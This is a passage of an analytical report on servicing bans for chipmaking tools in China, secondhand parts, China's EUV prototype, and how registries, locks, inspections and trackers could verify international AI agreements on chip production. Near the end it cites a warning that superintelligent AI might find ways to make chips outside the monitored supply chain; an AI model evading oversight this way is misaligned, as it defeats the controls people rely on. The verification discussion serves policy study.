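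Much of this work is continuous. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance, according to ChinaTalk. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) reports that ASML earned €2.76 billion from maintenance and field upgrades in the second quarter of 2026, about 30% of its revenue. Tokyo Electron's equivalent division brought in ¥626 billion in the year to March.

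IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the service revenue ASML has at stake in China is usually estimated at $1 to $1.5 billion. If that is a yearly figure, it comes to about $3 to $4 million for each of the 343 immersion scanners that CTS counted, or 4 to 6% of what an NXT:1980i cost. The actual figure per immersion scanner must be lower, because the revenue also covers work on dry scanners. ASML sold most of its dry scanners to China in 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

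### What independent firms can replace

| Item | Usual source | Prospects without the toolmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, chillers, power supplies | specialist firms that supply many toolmakers | good, since workshops can rebuild them and used ones are common |
| Etcher rings and liners | toolmakers and independent machine shops | good, though a poor copy can contaminate wafers |
| Circuit boards | toolmakers and their contractors | fair, until an obsolete chip on the board runs out |
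| Lasers for immersion scanners | Cymer and Gigaphoton | poor |
| Scanner lenses | Zeiss, through ASML | very poor, except from dismantled machines |
| Alignment and control software | toolmakers | poor |

Other companies make some of the critical parts in ASML's scanners. Zeiss, the German optics company, told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*. Most of the lasers come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary based in San Diego, and Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. A laser supplier might be willing to deliver to a fab that ASML can no longer visit. ChinaTalk finds the MATCH Act's wording too vague to tell whether the supplier would be allowed to, and expects the US government to enforce only the minimum.

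A Chinese firm, Beijing RSLaser, has supplied light sources for older domestic machines and is reportedly working on one for a 28 nm tool. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy but keeping it stable at such high power is difficult. A Chinese laser fitted to an ASML scanner would also have to work with ASML's dose control and software.

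The toolmaker's monopoly on simpler parts is weaker than its contracts suggest. ChinaTalk writes that unauthorized suppliers are common in the industry because designs leak to companies that aren't supposed to have them. A leaked drawing is enough to copy a bracket or a chamber liner, but it helps much less with a lens, whose quality depends on polishing and measuring methods that the drawing doesn't show.

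### How fast output falls when support stops

Most published accounts of what happens to chipmaking tools without servicing are forecasts. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect advanced tools in China to be inoperable within a year of losing service. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says yields would degrade within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source for the figure. In PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access* (2024), Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) was more cautious about timing, predicting a steady decline with the owner fighting "a sort of rearguard action".

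3DTested's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, apparently a copy of a 2024 trade-press article, said that SMIC's best scanners might be inoperable by 2025 without maintenance and spare parts. At the time, Bloomberg was reporting that the Netherlands would let ASML's licenses for such work lapse at the end of the year, according to *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024). SMIC's continued production doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because in June 2026 ChinaTalk still described ASML as servicing advanced Chinese fabs.

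Fabs that lost support offer better evidence, though none lost all of it under controlled conditions. The Chinese company Fujian Jinhua was setting up a new DRAM plant when the United States put it on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the plant missed its planned start of volume production. Like Angstrem-T in Russia, the plant had untested tools and no income from chip sales.

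YMTC was already making flash memory in volume when American engineers left in October 2022, and it continued production afterward. TNW reports that YMTC and CXMT have since stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. American toolmakers also can't service SMIC's advanced lines, but those lines still make Huawei's AI chips, so SMIC must have kept its American etchers and inspection tools running, replaced them, or done some of each.

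These cases count against the prediction of a shutdown within a year, at least for American tools. They are weaker evidence about scanners, because Dutch and Japanese companies kept servicing their own machines throughout. They also don't show how much extra the fabs spent on parts, or how much higher their yields would have been with normal support.

Western toolmakers stopped supporting Russian fabs in 2022. Three years later, the chipmaker Mikron was still making 180 nm chips and needed more capacity. Fabs of that generation can evidently run for several years on stored, used and improvised parts. Their processes also tolerate errors that would ruin a 7 nm wafer.

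The date on which tools become "inoperable" is a poor measure of the effect of cutting off support, because an advanced fab could lose much of its output before any machine stopped for good. In an illustrative case, slower repairs cut a scanner's availability from 75% to 60%, and poorer alignment cuts the yield on a large AI chip from 20% to 15%. The fab then makes 40% fewer good dies, because the two losses multiply.

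### Tools taken apart for parts

A fab that has a broken tool and no help from the toolmaker can look for the same part in another machine. SurplusGLOBAL, the South Korean dealer, dismantles tools for parts through a business called Harvest. According to SEMI (2026), it had dismantled about 60 tools by early 2026 and planned to dismantle 200 to 300 during the year. Dismantling 300 would be about five times the total so far, but only about 13% of the number of tools the company trades in an average year.

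When a discontinued part fails, a whole tool can sit idle while the fab searches brokers and repair shops for a replacement, so the fab may pay well for one. A dealer can therefore sometimes earn more by selling a worn-out machine for parts than by selling it whole. One dealer, SurplusGLOBAL, tests and photographs the parts and uses AI and text-recognition software to create listings from their labels. It groups the listings by the tool the parts came from, which is how maintenance engineers look for them. The company says the shortage of old spares is spreading to 300 mm tools built before 2010.

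Toolmakers supply refurbished parts too. About 1,800 of ASML's PAS 5500 machines were still in use in 2023, and ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* says some customers keep theirs running with refurbished parts.

Taking parts from broken machines can slow the decline of a fleet that nobody supports. Suppose 100 identical scanners each have a one-in-five chance every year of breaking a module that the owner can't buy. If the owner sets the broken machines aside, 80 scanners still work after one year and 51 after three. But if the breakdowns fall evenly on five kinds of module, the first broken machine still has four good modules, which can repair the next four machines. At best, only one breakdown in five then puts a machine out of use, leaving 96 after one year and 88 after three. This doesn't work for a part that wears out at about the same rate in every machine, such as a laser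 chamber, because the donor's part is as worn as the one it would replace.

Parts are much harder to follow than whole machines. SurplusGLOBAL's marketplace lists about 100 parts for every whole machine. A scanner travels in a truckload of crates with its model and serial number on the paperwork, but a sensor or circuit board fits in a courier's parcel. Once a dealer has taken a machine apart, inspectors can no longer use its serial number to find it.

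The law also treats parts unevenly. The American export control entry for the most capable tools, 3B001, covers components specially designed for them, but usually not a pump or power supply that fits many kinds of machine. A customs officer who finds an unlabeled board in a box would have to find out which tool it came from and whether shipments to the buyer's fab need a license.

Some of these parts can improve tools as well as repair them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, citing a Financial Times investigation, says that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers have bought wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems on secondary markets. Some of the parts came from machines dismantled outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated them.

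ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance on these scanners but not to improve them beyond narrow limits. An independent engineer who replaces a worn stage with one from a newer model both repairs and improves the scanner. If the old stage needed replacing, officials would have trouble proving that the owner wanted better alignment.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The most ambitious known use of salvaged parts is a Chinese attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory finished a prototype in early 2025 that fills nearly a whole factory floor. When the article came out that December, the machine was generating EUV light but had not made any working chips.

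The account comes mainly from two people with knowledge of the project. They said the government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the work consider 2030 more realistic. Huawei coordinates the companies and state research institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters' questions.

The team salvages some components from older ASML machines and buys others, made by ASML's suppliers, on secondhand markets, sometimes through chains of intermediaries that hide the final buyer. The prototype also uses export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to one of the two people and another source. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.

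Reuters' sources said that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment. Reuters found from listings on Alibaba Auction that older ASML lithography equipment had sold at auction in China as recently as October 2025. These open sales make the sources' account more believable, but Reuters did not trace any of the lots to Shenzhen or say that they included EUV equipment.

About 100 recent university graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera at each desk records the steps, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus. Parts that are worn out or from the wrong model can still be useful for this work. Even one part may show what materials the maker used, how tightly the pieces fit and the order in which they were assembled.

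The sources gave more credit to the former ASML engineers who built the machine than to the parts, and said reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without them. China had begun a recruitment drive in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Some recruits worked under false names, which one of them discovered when meeting former colleagues who were also using aliases.

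Optics are the main weakness. The team has struggled to get anything comparable to the mirrors Zeiss makes for ASML, each of which takes months to produce. A research institute in Changchun got the light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work. ASML's first EUV prototype worked in 2001 and its machines produced the first commercial chips in 2019, which suggests the team may have a long way to go. A Chinese team could go faster because it knows the approach works and has ASML's design to study.

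### What has emerged since

In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders that an EUV machine might have reached China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in IO+'s *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (2026). ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. SoylentNews' *ASML denies it has ever shipped an EUV scanner to China* reports that officials said they had information that ASML had exported equipment linked to EUV systems, including gear for transporting them, but that they disclosed no evidence.

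A complete EUV machine would be very hard to smuggle and set up. It weighs 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes and needs long installation and calibration (Liu, 2026, *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*). An internal ASML presentation counted 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired, none of them in China. The denial doesn't contradict the December account, because parts could have reached Shenzhen from ASML's suppliers or other owners without ASML shipping them. A retired machine has about 100,000 components, so locating its frame doesn't establish where all of them went.

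Since the Reuters report, nobody has publicly confirmed that the prototype has made a working chip. According to Tom's Hardware, no primary source confirmed earlier claims in Chinese media that Huawei would start trial production with EUV in 2025. At a Shanghai trade fair in autumn 2026, the startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source rated at over 15 watts but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares that with 125 to 150 watts in early versions of an ASML production model. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure power at the plasma, before the mirrors lose much of it. The company expects to need three to five more years to bring its technology to market.

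Salvaged parts have been of more practical use in Chinese immersion scanners. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company whose machine has been on trial at SMIC since 2025, uses Zeiss projection lenses, two people told the Financial Times. Industry insiders said such lenses were available on China's secondary market. The immersion scanners that went into production in 2026 also contain some critical parts from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026).

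Yuliangsheng expects to build 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026. If each one needs a lens from an old ASML scanner, it adds capacity only if the old scanner was idle, broken or abroad. Taking the lens out of a working machine in China would replace a proven scanner with an unproven one. Secondhand lenses can supply a small first series, but a company planning to make 20 machines a year, and then more, would soon have to make its own lenses. Huawei's investment arm has invested in an optics company, Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, presumably for that reason.

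Parts from dismantled machines therefore add little production capacity by themselves. Their larger effect may come later, if engineers learn to make new parts by studying them. However, TrendForce relayed an unconfirmed report of a failed attempt to reverse-engineer an ASML machine in China, which suggested that such efforts may destroy valuable equipment instead of advancing Chinese technology.

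### The case for denying service

The MATCH Act, which Congress may pass before the end of 2026, would require licenses for servicing at the Chinese fabs it covers. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) argued that Dutch and Japanese parts and servicing help China maintain its advanced tools. According to IBS Electronics' *U.S. lawmakers push to close export control on chipmaking tools*, US lawmakers wrote in a letter that gaps in the controls are difficult to close once equipment has crossed the border. They called for country-wide limits on tools, subcomponents and servicing. Jim Risch, who introduced the Senate bill, says in Wccftech's *China’s Chip Industry Depends on One Key Piece of Equipment from ASML* that he wants to close "servicing" loopholes.

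A service ban could affect machines that officials have lost track of, a practical advantage that its supporters could make more of. An end-use check works only if officials find the machine, and a resale rule works only if they hear about the sale. A service ban would apply to a few large companies that keep good records, and the third owner of a smuggled scanner would have to reveal where it was to get help from ASML.

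TrendForce expects maintenance limits to have a more lasting effect than a ban on new sales, mainly by raising costs and slowing expansion. ChinaTalk thinks actually losing ASML's machines could end advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years, but doubts that the bill would stop Chinese fabs.

### The case against it

Most of the engineers who maintain foreign tools in China are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally, and many firms in the industry use subcontractors. ChinaTalk points out that these people would stay if the foreign companies left, and could do the same work for Chinese employers at higher pay. ASML sends specialists from abroad for some jobs, so local staff could not do everything.

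Another objection is that a ban would help a Chinese competitor learn the technology. @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, the state-owned company now building immersion scanners. It could hire ASML's local staff, take scanners apart and mine their data. Critics quoted by IO+ also expect Chinese chipmakers to take apart, modify and copy the machines they have.

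Aishengna is well funded, with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) from two state-owned shareholders, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. It shares an address with Yuliangsheng and has reportedly absorbed some of that company's staff, though the Financial Times still describes Yuliangsheng as building its own machine.

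Chinese engineers are already taking ASML components apart while ASML services the fabs, so a ban on that servicing would not start the reverse engineering. But it could give Chinese companies access to running machines if they took over the maintenance. Engineers can't learn from an isolated component how often it fails, how the lens changes as it heats up or which corrections keep thousands of wafers aligned. A company that maintained a few hundred scanners would collect such data every day and could use it to improve its own designs.

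ASML's presence probably also discourages owners from experimenting with their machines. A fab that opens up a scanner worth some $73 million risks losing the toolmaker's help if something goes wrong. Without that help, owners would have less to lose by experimenting, and Chinese customers would have a stronger reason to accept weaker domestic machines. In Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*, Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center says American controls have already "created a business case for Chinese lithography".

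### Is it the strongest control left?

For immersion scanners, denying service is probably a stronger control than visits or resale licenses, which don't reduce what a machine can make. Cutting off photoresist may stop the scanners faster. Immersion lithography needs a special photoresist that comes mostly from Japanese companies and keeps only for months, so a fab can't stockpile enough for many years. The cutoff would also affect every immersion scanner, whoever serviced it, and a Chinese repair company couldn't get around it by taking a scanner apart.

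A service ban might also reduce production of other chips more than that of the AI chips it is aimed at. SMIC needs only about 14 to 33 scanners to make 60,000 advanced wafers a month, or up to 49 if they run half the time. If a fifth of China's 343 immersion scanners failed for good every year, about 112 would still work after five years. Beijing could reserve the best for SMIC and use others for parts. Moving and recalibrating scanners without ASML would be difficult, and many of those still running might no longer align well enough for 7 nm work. Even so, makers of car chips and memory would probably lose machines first. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that a cutoff would reduce production at CXMT and YMTC and push up memory prices during a shortage.

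How officials grant servicing licenses could matter as much as whether they require them. They could allow basic repairs, refuse upgrades and threaten to withdraw support from an owner that moved a scanner to a production line for advanced chips. That threat works only while the owner still depends on ASML, and officials would lose it if they cut off all support.

Denying service is a much weaker control on etchers, deposition tools and cleaning equipment, because Chinese companies can already supply many of the parts or a whole new machine. It is weaker still on the 200 mm tools that make up much of the secondhand trade. Many of their owners have managed without the toolmaker for years by buying circuit boards from dealers and having local workshops rebuild their pumps.

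## Tracking machines and inspecting factories

If a government knew where every chipmaking tool was, it could direct its inspections and service bans at the right buildings. Toolmakers and traders already have some ways to locate tools, but most depend on the owner's cooperation. Several proposals for international agreements on AI also require this information, because they start from a complete list of the relevant fabs.

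### A registry of serial numbers

Each entry in a registry would hold a tool's model, serial number, owner and address. The owner would tell a national authority or an international body about every sale or move. Nothing has to be attached to the machine, so a stepper built in 2000 can go on the registry as easily as a new scanner.

Toolmakers could supply the registry's first entries from their sales records, some of which the House Select Committee on the CCP has already obtained. The list would be short for the rarest machines. ASML internally counted 340 EUV systems, including retired ones, and CTS, a Washington think tank, counted 343 immersion scanners imported by Chinese-owned fabs. A registry of every tool would be much larger. If the 1,326 working fabs in the OECD's database have an average of 300 tools each, it would need about 400,000 entries, plus entries for the machines in warehouses.

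Sales records go out of date once owners resell their machines. Moov warned in 2022 that regulators would keep overlooking the secondhand market until someone formally measured it. A registry would measure the market, but only the sales that owners report.

Dismantling makes serial numbers less useful, because a refurbisher can build one working scanner out of three broken ones, and the number on the frame then does little to identify the parts inside. Registering a scanner's projection lens would make more sense, since it is the hardest part to replace. Engineers already measure each lens's distortion when they match scanners to one another, so an inspector with a test wafer might be able to recognize a registered lens in a different frame by its distortion. But adjusting a lens changes its distortion, and nobody seems to have tried the method for this purpose.

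### Remote diagnostics

A modern tool logs its alarms, its sensor readings and the number of wafers it processes. If the customer agrees, the toolmaker receives some of these data over a network and uses them to predict breakdowns. The wafer count would interest an inspector most because it shows how heavily the machine is used, though it doesn't show which chips are on the wafers. The names of the recipes and masks might indicate that, but fabs guard them closely.

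Old tools can be easier to connect than their age suggests. By 2000, many supported SECS/GEM, a standard that lets a machine report events to the fab's control computer. A small relay could forward wafer counts to someone outside the fab. But the data would pass through the owner's network first, so the owner could edit them. The owner could also unplug the relay.

For most used tools, remote diagnostics end with the first owner's service contract, and a buyer who relies on independent engineers may never sign a new one. A ban on servicing would also end remote diagnostics, a drawback that its supporters should take into account. If ASML had to withdraw from a Chinese fab, it would lose its best way of knowing whether a scanner was still there and still running.

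### Locks that detect a move

Japanese manufacturers of machine tools, the computer-controlled lathes and mills that cut metal parts, have fitted them with relocation locks for years. The most precise models need export licenses because they can make parts for weapons. When someone moves a protected machine, a sensor trips and the controller stays locked until the manufacturer supplies a code. The manufacturer first asks who has the machine, where it is and what it will make.

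The basic lock transmits nothing, so the manufacturer learns that a machine has moved when the new owner asks for the code to unlock it. This would suit used chipmaking tools, because a dealer who buys for stock can't yet name the final user. The check on that user can wait until a fab tries to start the machine.

The evidence about locks on resold machine tools comes mostly from dealers, who warn in sale notices that a machine may need unlocking, and from buyers, who complain about fees and delays. These complaints suggest that the locks do stop machines and make new owners contact the manufacturer. But a buyer who bypassed the sensor or replaced the controller would have no reason to complain in public. No manufacturer appears to have published how many unlocking requests it refused, or how many locked machines it later found running without a code. Japanese machine tools have still reached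 Russian arms factories, though public reports rarely establish whether a particular machine had a working lock.

Adding a good lock to a chipmaking tool built in 2000 would be hard. A motion sensor wired to the power supply is easy to install, but a technician can easily bypass it. A stronger lock has to be part of the control software, so the toolmaker would have to rewrite programs for computers it may no longer support. The best time to add one is during refurbishment, when toolmakers often replace the old controller anyway.

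Dealers could fairly object that a lock gives the toolmaker power over a market in which it competes. A toolmaker that sells refurbished machines could make independent dealers' machines less attractive through slow service and high unlocking fees. A rule could reduce this risk by capping the fee, setting a deadline for unlocking and allowing only the licensing authority to refuse a request.

### Remote disabling

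Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely shut down the EUV scanners it had supplied to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that ASML had reassured the Dutch government about this ability when the two discussed a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Bloomberg didn't explain how long a skilled team would need to get the machines running again.

Remote shutdown works only if the machine is connected and its owner leaves the connection in place. TSMC would presumably cooperate during an invasion, but the third owner of a smuggled scanner would disconnect the machine before anyone could shut it down. A stepper from 2000 usually has no link to its toolmaker, and if one were added, the owner could disconnect it too.

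A permit that expires would avoid this weakness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes such permits for AI chips. The chip stops working unless a regulator renews its digitally signed license, so the owner can't escape the control by going offline. The renewed license can be delivered on a physical drive. A toolmaker could build the same feature into a new scanner's software.

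It would also let anyone who stole the signing key or seized the regulator's office halt much of the world's advanced chip production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about AI chips that lock themselves, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Even with that safeguard, chipmakers in countries that distrust the signatories would have a strong reason to buy tools without a lock, including used ones.

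### Trackers in transit

Moov attaches tracking devices and sensors to used tools in transit so buyers can follow the location and condition of their purchase. It also offers inspection by photograph for buyers who can't send an engineer. A tracker works on a machine of any age. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists GPS devices and video cameras among possible ways to monitor vehicles that carry AI chips or the machines that make them.

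Moov's tracking data go to the company and its customers, so a government would need a legal right to see the data. The tracking normally ends at delivery. A smuggler can defeat it before then by leaving the tracker in a warehouse while the machine travels on, or by faking the GPS signal, which Scher and Thiergart consider easy. A confirmed delivery address would still be valuable when a machine is resold between two foreign countries, because officials often know nothing about such sales.

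| Method | What it records | Who receives it | Can it be added to a tool from 2000? | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | owner, address, serial number | a public authority | yes | unreported sales, dismantling |
| Remote diagnostics | alarms, sensor readings, wafer counts | the toolmaker, if the owner agrees | often, through a relay | end of the service contract |
| Relocation lock | that someone moved the machine | the toolmaker, when the owner asks for a code | poorly, unless it gets a new controller | a bypassed sensor or replaced controller |
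| Remote disabling | nothing necessarily; it sends a command | the machine | rarely | disconnection |
| Transit tracker | location and condition on the way | the seller and the buyer | yes | delivery, removal or a faked signal |

The realistic choice for old machines is therefore a registry, with trackers for shipments. Both depend on honest reporting, so someone has to visit factories to check that the reports are true.

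### What AI agreements would require of fabs

Baker offers the most detailed plan for checking the machines themselves. He imagines a treaty that requires states to report the location, specifications and unique identifiers of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He describes how a state could cheat and how inspectors could respond. He presents the scheme as an illustration, not a policy proposal.

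A declared fab might make more chips than it reports. In Baker's scheme, inspectors could put instruments on its machines or power systems to measure production, compare its purchases of materials with its stated output, and permanently monitor what leaves the site. The fab might also hide extra machines, so inspectors would look for them, compare the building with its declared plans to find secret rooms, and watch for machines or components coming in. An owner might report a machine as scrapped but sell it, so inspectors would watch the destruction or record it with cameras.

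Power meters would work on old tools because they don't need access to the tools' software. Witnessed destruction is harder to reconcile with the trade in spare parts, because inspectors would have to insist on crushing lenses and stages that other fabs want. As an alternative for AI chips, Baker mentions storing them until they are obsolete. That wouldn't work for lithography tools, which stay useful for decades.

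*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to set an upper limit on its output. Counting the machines is the better method because they are often the bottleneck. The limit is still loose, because estimates of the exposures needed for a 7 nm-class wafer without EUV differ by more than a factor of two.

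They also write that inspectors who found EUV machines could tell relatively easily what kind of chips the fab could make. But a fab without them may still be making AI chips, as SMIC does with immersion scanners. Another of their suggestions is to take sample chips partway through production and check them for required safety mechanisms, which works whatever machines the fab uses.

Scher and Thiergart propose registering the main production facilities and requiring companies to document each transfer and storage of components in the chip supply chain. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track supplies, from raw materials to cleanroom parts and EUV machines. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this tracking would take one to three years to set up, and fab inspections less than a year. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, which assume political will on the scale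 of the American response to the September 11 attacks.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a later paper that Scher co-wrote, rates the readiness of fab inspections as only medium, whereas the earlier report rated their feasibility high. The two scales differ, which explains at least part of the gap. In the earlier report, "high" means that there are no major technological hurdles, and in the later one, "medium" means that putting the method into practice takes significant effort, so both ratings can be true of fab inspections.

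Baker and colleagues focus on the chips. Inspectors would check the location and owner of randomly chosen AI chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting people who own only a few. They also consider chips that block prohibited work, but point out that such locks give assurance only after someone has found the chip factories.

These plans all focus on cutting-edge production and don't make clear how they would treat older tools. Baker's declarations would cover a used scanner that makes AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart's chain of custody might cover its sale. An immersion scanner in a 28 nm fab is a harder case, because it makes no AI chips now but could do so after its owner upgrades the line or sells the machine. A treaty that listed machines by current use would miss it. Listing them by capability would solve the problem but would mean inspecting many fabs that have never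 made an AI chip.

### Finding a fab that nobody declared

Baker says governments could detect undeclared fabs by looking for secret construction with satellites and other national intelligence, checking suppliers' sales for unexplained purchases, and inspecting suspicious sites at short notice. Scher and Thiergart would also use human sources and possibly keep track of the hundreds to thousands of specialists who know how to design chips, make them or develop advanced AI. They think it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret. Barnett and colleagues think monitoring for new fab construction is ready to use.

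That confidence is easier to justify for a newly built fab than for one fitted out with used tools. A new fab needs a huge building, a water plant and gas storage, all of which are visible from above. But Texas Instruments and Angstrem-T both put their used tools into existing buildings, and fitting out a building is less conspicuous than constructing one. Wasil and colleagues list chip manufacturing among the activities that remote sensing could detect, but the signs they describe, such as specialized cooling units and heat from processors, are signs of data centers.

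Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for unusual imports of hardware, equipment or raw materials. These data have a similar gap, because a state that equipped a secret fab with machines already in the country would import no tools, though it would still need materials.

Baker draws a lesson from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Its original system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The agency has investigated secret facilities in four countries, in three of them mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies.

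The Chinese EUV prototype in Shenzhen fits this pattern. The public learned of it from people with knowledge of the project, most of a year after the team finished it, though governments may have known sooner.

A secret fab would need engineers for every type of tool, which would give human sources many chances to notice it. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as three separate layers of verification. An interviewee who had worked in hardware manufacturing told them that many people in a company would normally know about a change to a chip's design, because several have to approve it. A state can still vet its staff, keep teams apart and punish leaks, and Baker and colleagues admit they don't know how reliable the three layers would be.

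Inspectors would at least have time to look for a secret project before it started production. Even an experienced company like Texas Instruments needed up to two years to start production with used tools. A secret project would probably take longer, and it would be buying supplies and running test wafers for much of that time.

### A register for advanced AI chips

Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, while Barnett and colleagues refer to dozens of highly advanced fabs. The OECD lists 48 that can make logic chips below 20 nm. The figures probably differ because the sources use different cutoffs, and even the highest is a manageable number of sites to inspect.

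Baker judges what AI inspections would cost by comparing them with the IAEA's. The agency carried out 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 and has about 700 facilities under safeguards, or roughly four inspections per facility each year. At that rate, 48 fabs would need about 200 inspections a year.

The register would also have to include immersion scanners in other fabs and contain few mistakes. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips running for a year. A single immersion scanner in a well-equipped fab could print enough large dies for that, even with poor yields. A register that omitted one of China's 343 scanners would be 99.7% complete, but the missing scanner could be the one used for a violation.

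A scanner can't make chips on its own, however, and inspectors could also find an undeclared fab by tracking the other things it needs. Photoresist may be the most useful of these to monitor, because a fab buys a scanner once but uses up photoresist with every exposure and can't stockpile it for long. If the Japanese companies that supply most immersion photoresist reported their deliveries, inspectors could compare each fab's purchases with its declared production. An undeclared fab would have to find a new supplier or get photoresist through another fab, whose purchases would then look too high for its declared production.

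Monitors at the gates of a declared fab would also have a reasonable chance of noticing a large shipment of finished wafers being smuggled out. At a 20% yield, 10,000 good dies of 800 mm² would take about 780 wafers, or more than 30 boxes of 25.

Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler rule, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips, which they say rival states could easily verify. Satellites and electricity data can show that a fab has shut down, but finding out what a running fab makes requires inspectors. Their argument works for a fab that makes only advanced chips. It is less convincing for plants with immersion scanners that would stay open to make 28 nm chips or memory, because a plant that switched some of its machines to AI chips would look the same from outside.

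The list would probably have to grow over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI training becomes about three times more efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. If an agreement aims to prevent a particular capability, the number of chips needed to reach it falls every year, and slower chips from older fabs become good enough. Scher and Thiergart also warn that superintelligent AI might develop new ways of making advanced chips that avoid the monitored supply chain.

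### A register for microcontrollers

Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme would bar fabs from selling processors without built-in safety checks. If the ban covers microcontrollers, many more fabs would have to be registered.

The OECD's database lists 244 fabs that can make mature logic chips and doesn't show the chip type for another 375, so between 244 and 619 fabs might need checking. Inspecting each one four times a year would take about 1,000 to 2,500 inspections, which would be expensive but not impossible. The higher figure approaches the IAEA's entire workload. The list of fabs would also keep changing. According to Moov, the number of 200 mm fabs rose from 184 in 2016 to 216 in 2022, a net gain of about five a year.

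Inspectors could save effort by ranking the fabs. Wasil and colleagues point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects plants more intensively when their chemicals are more dangerous. A similar ranking would put fabs with EUV or immersion scanners first and 200 mm fabs last. That order makes sense for AI chips, but 200 mm fabs are among those that matter for microcontrollers.

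Random checks would help less than one might hope. Baker gives a formula for the number of items that inspectors have to examine:

checks needed = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here p is the chance of catching a violation, M is the number of items that break the rules and N is the total. If six of 619 fabs were cheating, inspectors would need about 240 randomly chosen visits for a 90% chance of reaching at least one of the six. If only one was cheating, they would have to visit 557 different fabs for the same chance. They would also have to recognize the violation.

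Testing finished chips could be much cheaper if those from undeclared fabs were spread evenly through the market. Suppose the world makes 30 billion microcontrollers a year, and one undeclared 200 mm scanner accounts for 170 million of them. By the same formula, testing about 400 randomly chosen chips would give a 90% chance of finding one from the undeclared fab. A careless manufacturer's chips might be spread evenly, but a government that made microcontrollers for its own drones wouldn't sell any.

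Such a government would need very little capacity. Under the same assumptions as for the 200 mm scanner, 10,000 working microcontrollers fit on two wafers, which someone could carry out of a fab in a bag. A university laboratory can produce many times that number in one batch. The steppers needed are common on the used market, and China makes new ones.

Someone evading controls might not need a fab at all, because they could use older chips, which Wasil and colleagues list as one way to avoid detection through customs data. For AI, this would take more and more electricity compared with using new chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for a decade, a ten-year-old AI chip would need about 110 times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. But a ten-year-old microcontroller can still open a valve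 as well as when it was new. Billions of microcontrollers are already in warehouses and working equipment, and a new rule for fabs wouldn't affect any of them. Wasil and colleagues suggest retrofitting existing AI chips or phasing them out. For microcontrollers, that would mean opening up or replacing cars, pumps and factory machines.

Checking that new AI chips contain the required safety mechanisms is also difficult, and Barnett and colleagues give it their lowest readiness rating. Baker and colleagues discuss one way to do this, which is to remove a sample chip's layers, scan the circuits and compare them with the approved design. Microcontrollers are cheap enough to destroy, and their coarser circuits are easier to scan, but they come in thousands of designs, each of which would need its own comparison.

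| | Advanced AI chips | Microcontrollers |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs to register | fewer than 20 to 48, plus others with immersion scanners | 244 to 619 |
| Lithography tool needed | immersion or EUV scanner | i-line or KrF machine, widely available used |
| Wafers for 10,000 good chips | about 780 (300 mm) | 2 (200 mm) |
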